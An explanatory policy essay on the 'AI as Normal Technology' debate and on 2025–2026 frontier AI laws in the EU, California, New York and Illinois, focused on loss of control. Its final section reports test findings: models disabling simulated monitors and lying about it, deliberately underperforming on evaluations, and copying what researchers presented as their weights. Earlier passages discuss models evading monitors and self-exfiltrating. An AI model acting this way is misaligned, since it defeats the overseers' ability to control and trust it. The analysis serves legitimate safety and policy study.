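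Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades, even if invention is very fast, because those effects depend on the slower steps of application and adoption. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Application turns a method into a product that does a particular job. Adoption happens when people and organisations start using the product and change how they work.

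Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little effect on measured productivity. The gains came when factory owners rebuilt their plants around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Generative AI seemed to be spreading faster, with 40% of American adults using it in August 2024, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

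Safety requirements further slow the development and use of AI where mistakes are dangerous. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of learning on real roads had to be safe enough to permit the next.

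### Capability without power

Narayanan and Kapoor then separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. A brilliant prisoner, for example, has great capability but little power. In the usual account of loss of control, AI systems gain power as they become more capable, until they have enough to escape control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability is likely to keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that power has to increase with it.

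Narayanan and Kapoor disagree here with people who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Those people doubt that anyone could keep such a system from gaining power, so they put their hopes in alignment, the effort to give AI systems the aims their developers intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would intervene earlier, by limiting the power that even a very capable system receives. Stix and colleagues similarly proposed restricting the access and permissions of AI systems.

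The tools for doing this are mostly old ones from engineering and computer security:

- **Audits** check, before release and at intervals afterwards, whether a system does what it is meant to do.
- **Monitoring** calls in a person when a system behaves unexpectedly.
- **Least privilege** gives a system only the access its task requires. A coding agent without permission to delete a production database cannot wipe it.
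- **Fail-safes and circuit breakers** put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, or stop it when it crosses a set limit. Stock exchanges adopted new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part.
- **Reversible actions** let people undo what a system has done.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose having a human approve every action an AI takes. They expect that the human would either approve actions without properly checking them or slow the product down so much that it loses to a faster, less safe rival. They predict instead that overseeing AI will become a growing part of many people's jobs.

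Narayanan and Kapoor also think dangerous systems will fail early. Suppose a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible breaks traffic laws or steals. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with an important decision. This argument holds for a clumsy or over-literal system but is much weaker for one that behaves properly whenever it recognises a test, and Bengio and colleagues found that models now recognise tests more often. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models already show some deception, but call it "a mere engineering problem". They expect better AI to help people detect it, and note that developers can examine a model's internals.

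### Resilience and reducing uncertainty

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should learn more before they restrict AI development. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. For example, early in 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. To reduce uncertainty about AI, governments could fund research on how criminals actually use it, require companies to report failures, and tell researchers which kinds of evidence would be useful.

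"AI as Normal Technology" argues that policy should aim mainly for resilience, the capacity of a society to take a shock and keep functioning. This involves acting before harm occurs, but mostly to limit damage and speed recovery. The paper contrasts resilience with nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open models. It argues that nonproliferation cannot last, because the technical knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. Nonproliferation would also leave many products dependent on the same few models, so one flaw could affect them all, just as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread widely in the 2000s.

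Because Narayanan and Kapoor distrust probability estimates of catastrophe, they favour measures that would help however AI develops. These include early-warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. Other measures, such as promoting open models and having several regulators instead of one, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course.

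Resilience works well against deviation and bounded loss of control. A hospital with offline backups recovers sooner, whether a criminal or an AI agent locked its files, and hardened infrastructure could keep a bounded event from growing. Strict loss of control leaves no chance to recover, so only the part of resilience that prevents the event helps.

Narayanan and Kapoor also do not oppose regulation in general. They want strict rules on high-stakes uses, and they credit regulators with ending races to the bottom on safety in mining, meatpacking and aviation. A legal reviewer in Jotwell points out that their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs. The essay therefore offers little support for the ten-year moratorium, which would have removed many such laws.

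### A forecast that could fail

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external to those systems". Laws, budgets, access rights and organisations' habits all lie outside the model, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to hold even if AI systems learn to improve themselves. Their claim is bolder than the argument that today's models are too weak to escape control, which people have to reconsider with every new model.

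Interest in the essay surged in August 2025, when GPT-5 disappointed many users. Narayanan and Kapoor told these new readers that they might have misunderstood it. They wrote that neither a weak release nor a breakthrough the next day should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view.

A view that neither good nor bad models can affect risks being impossible to test. But Narayanan and Kapoor have named or implied several observations that would count against them:

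- **Strong artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a decade.** They define this, with their critics, as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans. If someone develops and deploys it by about 2035, they accept that their view has failed or is no longer useful.
- **Recursive self-improvement**, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still. They do not expect this to produce superintelligence, but admit they are more likely to be wrong if it is achieved.
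- **Clearly superhuman forecasting or persuasion.** They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform teams of trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A tie would fit the prediction, and a steady lead for AI would not.
- **Rapid adoption in high-stakes work.** They call the adoption rate of new applications a key measure to track, because regulators might not be able to intervene in time if it rose sharply.

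METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast by October 2026. This shifts the evidence somewhat toward self-improvement, though a doubling could also fit the gradual automation of research that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted.

The words "and should be" create a different difficulty because they make the thesis partly a recommendation. If a government abolished the external limits and lost control of an AI system, Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that it had ignored their advice. Legislators can still see that the forecast holds only if somebody keeps the limits in place.

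### Adoption inside AI companies

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied in mid-2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without their institutions being involved. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" after an update and posted abuse for hours. Its developer took it down only briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, describe careful progress from small tasks to large ones.

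Narayanan and Kapoor answered that such figures show how many people use AI, but not what they use it for. An American Medical Association survey also found that most doctors used AI, but it counted those who only had it transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

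Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about doctors. But average adoption, though important for productivity, matters very little for loss of control, which could begin with a single company. The AI Futures Project's strongest point is that an AI company is both the inventor of a new model and its first customer. Its staff are skilled at using AI, few regulations restrict them, and they can use a new model for research as soon as it exists. Decades passed between the first power stations and the modern factory, but the equivalent delay inside an AI company could be weeks. The AI Futures Project expects capability to rise rapidly as a result, after which the AI could help its owners overcome other obstacles, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape.

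Narayanan and Kapoor reply that laboratory research cannot produce everything that matters. A system meant to run a hospital has to learn from hospitals, and experiments on people and institutions take time however clever the experimenter is. The AI Futures Project counters that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. If future AI learns from experience as efficiently as people do, the long feedback loops get much shorter. Nobody has shown that human efficiency is the upper limit or that AI will reach it soon.

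Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about hospitals, slow adoption gives no protection against an agent that runs experiments and manages computers at an AI company. Such an agent already has the access it would need to copy itself or disable a monitor, and it would not need to understand hospitals to do either. Their remedies of audits, monitoring and least privilege all apply in that setting, but the law cannot rely on slow adoption there.

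### Competitive pressure on safeguards

External limits also last only as long as the people responsible want to keep them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies often compete by neglecting safety, but explain that this stops when regulation makes a company bear the cost of its own accidents. Among makers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that the outcome was worse in social media, because it is hard to prove which harms a recommendation algorithm caused.

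Whether an AI company would be more like Waymo or a social network depends on how visible its failures are. A car crash is obvious to everyone at the scene, but a model that evades a monitor inside a data centre may harm no customer, and outsiders may never hear of it. Competition gives the company little reason to fix such a fault unless the company has to report it.

Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason to expect countries to race each other in deploying AI carelessly, because accidents mostly hurt the country where they happen. They compare AI to nuclear power, which had no arms race, rather than to nuclear weapons. They wrote in April 2025 that there was no indication that governments were accepting more accidents at home to help their AI industries win abroad.

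In May 2025, a month after "AI as Normal Technology" appeared, the House passed a moratorium on state AI regulation. The moratorium would have removed rules on the use of AI as well as its development, partly to help the US compete with China, so the House vote is some evidence against the paper's argument. The Senate later voted 99 to 1 to drop the moratorium, which is evidence that lawmakers can resist this pressure.

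Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with nuclear power also excludes military AI, on the grounds that it involves secret capabilities and different dynamics. The AI Futures Project thinks this omits the central part of the problem. The US military buys its most advanced AI from civilian companies, and in 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. A government that sees these companies as part of its defence may hesitate to restrain them. The objection is serious because it concerns the same models that Narayanan and Kapoor expect civilian regulators to keep within limits.

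The AI Futures Project also doubts that ordinary controls would hold against a much more capable system. It agrees that they are valuable and buy time while AI is close to human level. But it compares relying on them later to running an intelligence agency with excellent computer security and no checks on whether its staff are enemy spies. The agency would also need loyal staff, because security alone would not stop a capable enough insider.

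Another objection was to calling the risk "speculative". In early March 2020, some people discounted a Covid pandemic because it required unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread in other countries as it had in Wuhan. The AI Futures Project argues that great uncertainty is no reason to act as if safety were certain. Narayanan and Kapoor do not quite recommend that, since they want defences and research now. But they put restrictions on development last, which is harmful if the danger arrives before the research is finished.

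### What the two sides agreed on

In July 2025 authors from both camps attended a two-day workshop, where they looked for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed and, to their surprise, found none. Three *AI 2027* authors, both *AI as Normal Technology* authors and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then wrote a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025).

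The three *AI 2027* authors agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI deployed within a decade would not be normal at all. In November 2025 the three put their median dates for strong AGI at 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

On policy, the agreement went a long way:

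- Nobody has solved alignment, and AI systems will go on being misaligned in ways that tests often miss. People should treat every system as possibly misaligned and limit its power accordingly.
- Current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, including data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decisions.
- The law should require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures. Independent auditors should test models during training as well as after it, and whistleblowers and outside researchers need protection.
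- Governments need their own experts to follow what AI companies are doing.
- Rapid gains in capability made in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for them.

This is a fairly full legislative programme, and it goes beyond the present-limits approach because auditing during training and watching for secret advances both guard against things that had not yet happened. Two groups whose forecasts differ by decades could support it because none of the measures depends on knowing which forecast is right. But *AI 2027* treats alignment as essential for strong AGI because it predicts that other controls will fail, while Narayanan and Kapoor think those controls can go on managing the effects of AI.

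The statement included a shared prediction that AI would not be able to operate autonomously for long periods before strong AGI. Six months later, Google cast doubt on this by announcing that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), writing with three colleagues in *AI as Normal Technology*, severely criticised the evidence because the "single prompt" ran to thousands of lines and Google published neither the code nor the logs. Yet they also wrote that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" of agents working almost autonomously on certain tasks for very long periods. This evidence does not refute the argument about external limits, but it means those limits must do more to constrain AI.

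### The case for resilience in 2026

By May 2026 the normal-technology view was familiar enough that the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* listed it among three views that shape policy debate. The other two are that AI is an overhyped "mirage" and that it will become an "autonomous power". That month Narayanan and Kapoor defended their policy advice against the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their account of how AI affects jobs but thought AI dangerous enough to justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies may release.

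Their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, gives three signs that a measure is extraordinary: it restricts people because of harm that has not yet occurred, burdens companies not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these apply, the stronger the justification must be. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to every measure. They call export controls on chips modest, and think voluntary testing before release could give defenders useful time if done well. But they estimate that open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restricting access would give defenders months at most. They would use that time to fund AI-assisted security testing at schools, hospitals and power grids, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

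In the same essay they say that their argument about misuse does not depend on slow adoption, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". The same is true of an AI agent that has escaped its developer's control, which can break into a computer without waiting for companies to reorganize their work. For active loss of control, the case for treating AI as normal therefore depends almost entirely on whether the defences are good enough.

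They acknowledged that the defences were weak, calling the US government's record on resilience underwhelming and saying they had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which both camps support. They blamed a political system with too many opportunities to block decisions, and warned that governments which neglect resilience may be forced into harsher and less effective measures later. Two months later, in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) presented resilience as a core part of a competitive national strategy to try to win over people who care most about the AI race.

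## Laws of 2025 and 2026 that tie duties to capability

Narayanan and Kapoor were still waiting for federal action on transparency in May 2026, but the European Union and several American states had already acted. By July, the EU, California, New York and Illinois all had laws imposing duties on developers of frontier models, and all four laws cover loss of control in some form. The laws build on a compromise between the present-limits and anticipatory approaches, in which legislators write the duty now and it takes effect when a measured condition is met.

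### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024) describes commitments under which, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. Karnofsky had worked on the idea with METR in 2023.

Karnofsky called the capability a tripwire. His main example was a model that can advise someone on building a chemical or biological weapon. He imagined a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model would cross the tripwire if its advice gave that person a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe, for instance more than 10%. The developer could then release the model only in a form that reliably kept determined users from getting such advice, and would have to store its weights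 where terrorists were very unlikely to steal them. A developer that could not do this should not even keep the model.

Like the milestones that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues proposed, such a commitment can win support from people with different forecasts, because sceptics would expect it to require little more than testing.

Testing is the hard part, because nobody can run the decisive experiment, which would mean letting volunteers build the weapon. So most developers set the model a much easier task, such as answering questions about biology. A model that does worse at this than a person without AI could hardly replace an expert adviser, but a good score does not prove that the model is dangerous. Karnofsky therefore recommended a buffer, with safeguards due once tests suggest the model is near the tripwire.

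By 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks of this kind, and 16 companies had promised to write one. OpenAI rated its models low, medium, high or critical in several risk categories. It would release a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if that rating was high or lower. Google DeepMind listed the capabilities it considered critical but decided case by case which safeguards each one required.

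Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He wanted regulation to follow once the methods had matured, which he thought might take about two years. He also warned that if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than risks that build up through many small incidents. They therefore suit passive loss of control poorly, because no single test result shows when people have handed over too much.

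### The California expert report

The experts whom Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047 took no position on any bill, but they did examine what should switch a duty on. In their June 2025 report, Bommasani and colleagues distinguished four kinds of threshold:

- **Developer:** the company's size, such as its number of employees.
- **Cost:** the resources that went into the model, such as training compute.
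- **Model:** what the model can do, as measured by tests.
- **Impact:** how widely people use the model, and for what.

A threshold should match the purpose of the law. For loss of control, this favours measured capability, which is closest to the danger. But developers also need to know early whether a threshold applies to them, they need an agreed way to measure it, and outsiders should be able to check the result. Capability does badly on early notice, because developers can only test a model once they have built it, and on measurement, because nobody has settled which tests to trust. It is easier for outsiders to check than compute, since they may be able to repeat a test, whereas checking a compute figure may require monitoring the developer's computers.

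Compute is easier to estimate early and to measure, but it is a poor proxy for risk. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that it should not be used alone and works best as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve closer examination.

They also warned against letting companies decide whether a law applies to them. New York City did so in its law on hiring software, and hardly any employers published the audits it required.

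### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", meaning models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and which could cause serious harm across society. The Act uses compute as evidence of capability. It presumes that a model has such abilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, though a developer can try to rebut the presumption.

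The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the Commission may consider the model's size, training data, test results and reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to a dangerous model that falls below the numerical thresholds.

Under the EU AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission's power to enforce them with fines began a year later.

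A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the law. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This description sets no minimum amount of damage, so it could cover an agent that wipes a database against instructions. Signatories also make if-then commitments by defining tiers of risk, based largely on capability, and planning the safeguards that each tier would require.

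### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and the law took effect in January 2026. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* called SB 53 a "weaker sequel" to the vetoed bill and an attempt to turn the expert report's recommendations into law.

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Because the definition depends on compute, California officials, unlike those in the EU, cannot extend it to a model trained with less compute, even if that model performs alarmingly well on a test.

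The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This threshold spares small firms, but it is based on sales, while the danger comes from research. A laboratory that had raised $2 billion from investors and sold nothing would not have to publish a safety framework, however capable its model.

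The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them, without meaningful human oversight;
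- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The last item names active loss of control in an American statute, which SB 1047 never quite did. The $1 billion threshold is slightly below the $1.4 billion at which Stix and colleagues place bounded loss of control. The definition mostly excludes passive loss of control, because a dependence that builds up over years is not a single incident.

A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities and how it responds if so. It must follow that framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This makes a company's if-then commitments legally binding, but the company still chooses the conditions and the responses. It may also change them, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

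Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. The law counts the theft or leak of a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, only if it results in death or bodily injury. Suppose a model copies its own weights to a rented server overnight, and engineers delete the copy in the morning. The company would have to report this only if the model had deceived it to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the model had merely used a permission that somebody forgot to remove, the company would probably not have to report it.

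This is a serious gap in a law meant to provide early warning. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended starting with a narrow set of reportable harms, because trivial reports had overwhelmed regulators elsewhere. But escapes in which nobody is hurt should be rare enough to report every one, and they are the best evidence lawmakers could get before a disaster. The EU's Code treats it as a serious security breach when a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems, and signatories must report such a breach within five days.

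### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December but objected that it imposed broad duties without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and does not include the ban on release.

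New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's, and lets its Department of Financial Services write further rules. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement. Unlike a licence, this requires the developer only to file the form and pay its share of the costs.

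Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, said in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* that the aim was to have safeguards "in place before a preventable catastrophe occurs". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three state laws share a core template, including definitions and thresholds.

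Illinois's main addition is a yearly independent audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* as a significant step beyond the other two states. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start in January 2028.

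### A large model under four laws

Suppose a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and releases it in Europe and all three states. The training compute is 30 times the European threshold and three times the American one. The table lists the company's main duties. Entries that mention the Code are for a company that has signed it.

| Duty | European Union | California | New York, from 2027 | Illinois, from 2027 |
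|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the authorities | Notify the Commission within two weeks | No registration | File a statement every two years | File a statement every year |
| Plan for severe risks | Assess and reduce them; the Code requires a framework | Publish a framework and follow it | As California, in more detail | As California, from 2028 |
| Report on a new model | Give the regulator a report under the Code | Publish a report that summarises risk assessments | As California | As California, in machine-readable form |
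| Report incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 |
| Get an outside check | Usually, under the Code | None | None | Yearly audit from 2028 |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

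The company could face a European fine of $300 million. A $1 million fine in California would be 0.01% of its revenue, so any deterrent there would have to come mostly from bad publicity and the risk of lawsuits.

None of the state laws requires a company to withhold a dangerous model or to have the shutdown capability that SB 1047 would have required. If a company's tests showed that its model could evade its monitors, the company would have to delay release under state law only if its own framework required it. In Europe, the company would have to reduce the risk regardless of what its framework said.

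### A smaller model run as many agents

Suppose another company trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the European threshold and a twentieth of the American one. It runs 10,000 copies as agents that divide up tasks, check one another's work and manage cloud computers for customers. The company has never trained a larger model.

The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois place no duties on this company. It needs no framework or audit and does not have to report an incident, even if its agents kill somebody. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents with smaller models. If the company had also trained a frontier model, California would protect safety staff who warned about the smaller one, because that part of SB 53 covers all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models.

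In Europe the company has the basic duties of any developer of a general-purpose model, such as documenting the model and summarising its training data. None of these duties concerns loss of control. The Commission could still designate the model as a systemic risk, but somebody would first have to notice the agents and persuade it to act. The criteria the Commission may consider include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

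It might seem that the state laws just need to count the compute that agents use while they work. Some arithmetic suggests otherwise. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. Producing one token afterwards takes about 2 × N. A model with 100 billion weights and 8.3 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs about 5 × 10^24 operations to train. If each of the 10,000 agents produces 50 tokens a second, together they use

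10,000 × 50 × 2 × 10^11 = 10^17 operations per second,

or about 3 × 10^24 a year. That is less than training took. Even if California counted all of it, the agents would need some 30 years to reach 10^26. Reading documents would add to the total, perhaps several times over, but the threshold would still be years away.

These agents differ from a chatbot with the same weights in their number, their access and how long they work without anyone checking. Compute, whether for training or use, measures none of these. In the terms that Bengio and colleagues use, a compute threshold is a rough measure of capability and doesn't measure opportunity. A law aimed at the agents would have to depend on how many of them run at once without human approval and which systems they can change.

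Using more agents does not always produce greater ability. Ten thousand average chess players voting on each move would not play like a grandmaster. Numbers help more in a search for security flaws, because agents can each check different places. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 floating-point operations is also probably well behind the frontier, so exempting it may be reasonable for now.

It will become less reasonable as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 5 × 10^24 in under three years. California's legislators anticipated this in the findings of SB 53, where they wrote that smaller companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that more legislation may then be needed. They chose to wait before regulating these models, with the timing problems that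 involves.

### Who measures the capability

The state laws use compute and revenue to determine which companies must have a framework, but each company, not the law, sets the capability thresholds in it. The laws follow the expert report's advice to use compute as a filter, but they leave the closer examination to the company.

That arrangement has a practical advantage, because no regulator knew in 2025 exactly which abilities would make escape possible, and companies can revise a framework much faster than a legislature can revise a statute. But it also gives companies a reason to make vague promises, because a company that commits to pause when a model can copy itself risks a fine if it carries on, while it could hardly break a commitment to "consider appropriate measures." New York asks developers to describe in detail how they handle each risk, which may help a little.

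Advocates of stricter rules doubted that California could enforce even the promises companies had made. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the state would have to rely on news reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois's audits answer much of this objection, because an independent auditor will see the unredacted documents each year. But the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, and could truthfully certify a company that had set its threshold far too high and then followed its framework exactly.

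The department could fill the gap by using New York's rulemaking power to require that thresholds meet a minimum standard. Europe's regulator can go further by demanding information and evaluating a model itself.

### Detecting the condition in time

A duty that depends on a capability test is only as reliable as the test. Like Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, Karnofsky doubted that tests could ever entirely rule out a dangerous capability, so he wanted skilled testers to have the time and resources to get the best performance they could from a model. He also warned that tests can overstate capability when a model passes only because it has memorised similar problems.

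His method of setting easier tasks is particularly weak for loss of control, because it assumes that the model is trying to succeed. Failing a biology exam is good evidence that a model cannot advise on weapons, provided it has no reason to fail on purpose. A model that can evade its monitors might have such a reason, so a poor result is less reassuring.

People may also see the condition met and decline to act. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes asking what commitments people would have written in 2020. It suggests they would have agreed to pause if AI appeared to behave deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. It argues that models have now done such things or come close, and concludes that companies should pause now.

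The argument relies on commitments that nobody made, and people in 2020 might have chosen badly. Deception in a contrived test may matter less than it would have seemed then. But frameworks that companies can rewrite do have a real weakness, because a threshold looks less alarming once a model is close to it, and by then the company has a product to sell. A legislature that fixed the threshold in advance would be harder to persuade later, but it might also be stuck with a bad one.

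### Models used only inside a company

Many of the most worrying scenarios begin before release, when a model does research or manages computers for its own developer. The state laws address this better than one might expect of transparency laws. A developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential, which should make companies franker.

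METR estimates that time horizons double every 89 days, so with a three-month reporting interval, a model's successor could handle tasks twice as long by the time officials read about the model. California lets the company propose another "reasonable schedule", while Illinois allows one only if its agency agrees. Companies have to summarise only the assessments they make, so a company that made few would have little to send unless its framework promised more.

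In the EU, developers must notify the Commission once they know that a model will pass the compute threshold, which can be before release. Signatories to the Code also accept duties during development. But most of the Act's duties apply to models on the market, and its preamble suggests that a model used only for internal processes may be exempt from them if those processes are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. A company that used its strongest model only internally might therefore have clearer legal duties under California law than under EU law.

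### How the thresholds change

Every fixed number in these laws will go out of date, and the laws differ in how quickly the numbers can be updated. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions of frontier models and developers by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but it cannot make the changes itself. It has to consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law applies to them and whether outsiders can check. SB 1047 would have had an agency update the compute threshold directly every year.

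Illinois's emergency management agency will recommend updates starting in January 2029. The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new statute, and New York's department can make rules within existing law.

Bommasani and colleagues wanted officials to be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its number. If California lowered its threshold to 10^24, it would catch the agents in the example, but it would also catch many harmless models that nobody runs as agents. A threshold based on access or autonomy would separate the two, but California would need another vote to adopt one.

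### Whether transparency laws only observe

Critics of SB 53 and its successors say that these laws inform the state of an approaching catastrophe without giving it any power to intervene. Some scholars call disclosure that replaces real change "transparency washing." The critics are mostly right about the state laws. Suppose a company truthfully reports that its model may be able to evade control and that it plans to release the model anyway. If the plan is consistent with the company's framework, the attorney general has no case under SB 53.

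Supporters reply that the reports will supply the evidence for stronger rules, which is what Casper and colleagues wanted from process regulation. Bommasani and colleagues also recommended a concrete plan for how officials will analyse companies' disclosures and use them in later decisions. None of the three states has such a plan or has decided what it will do if the reports are alarming. California's Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the legislature, which would then have to start writing a bill.

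The public may also get less evidence than supporters hope. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and companies can redact what they publish. From January 2027, California will release a yearly summary of incidents, with names removed and figures combined. If the first summary lists no loss of control, readers won't know whether every model stayed under control or one escaped control without hurting anyone.

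## What tests and incidents show about AI escaping control

If a duty applies only above a certain level of capability, someone has to measure that level. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues assessed how close AI systems were to being able to escape control and found "early signs" of the relevant capabilities, "but not at levels that would enable loss of control".

### What the February 2026 finding rested on

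The early signs came mostly from laboratory experiments published before December 2025. When researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated monitor and then made false statements about it. Others scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. During one such test, OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning, "Should we purposely sabotage ourselves to get deployed?"

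The reassuring half of the finding was based on models' failures. Agents lost track of their progress on long tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. They could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but an escape would need much longer sustained work. They also could not reliably complete the steps needed to copy themselves, such as passing a cloud computing company's identity checks. In one laboratory study, a model did copy to a new server what researchers had presented as its own weights, but the researchers had given it the opportunity.

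Bengio and colleagues considered the ability to combine these skills most important, and judged that no system of the time could use several together for long in the real world. When models misbehaved in laboratories, they usually failed in basic ways or researchers detected them.

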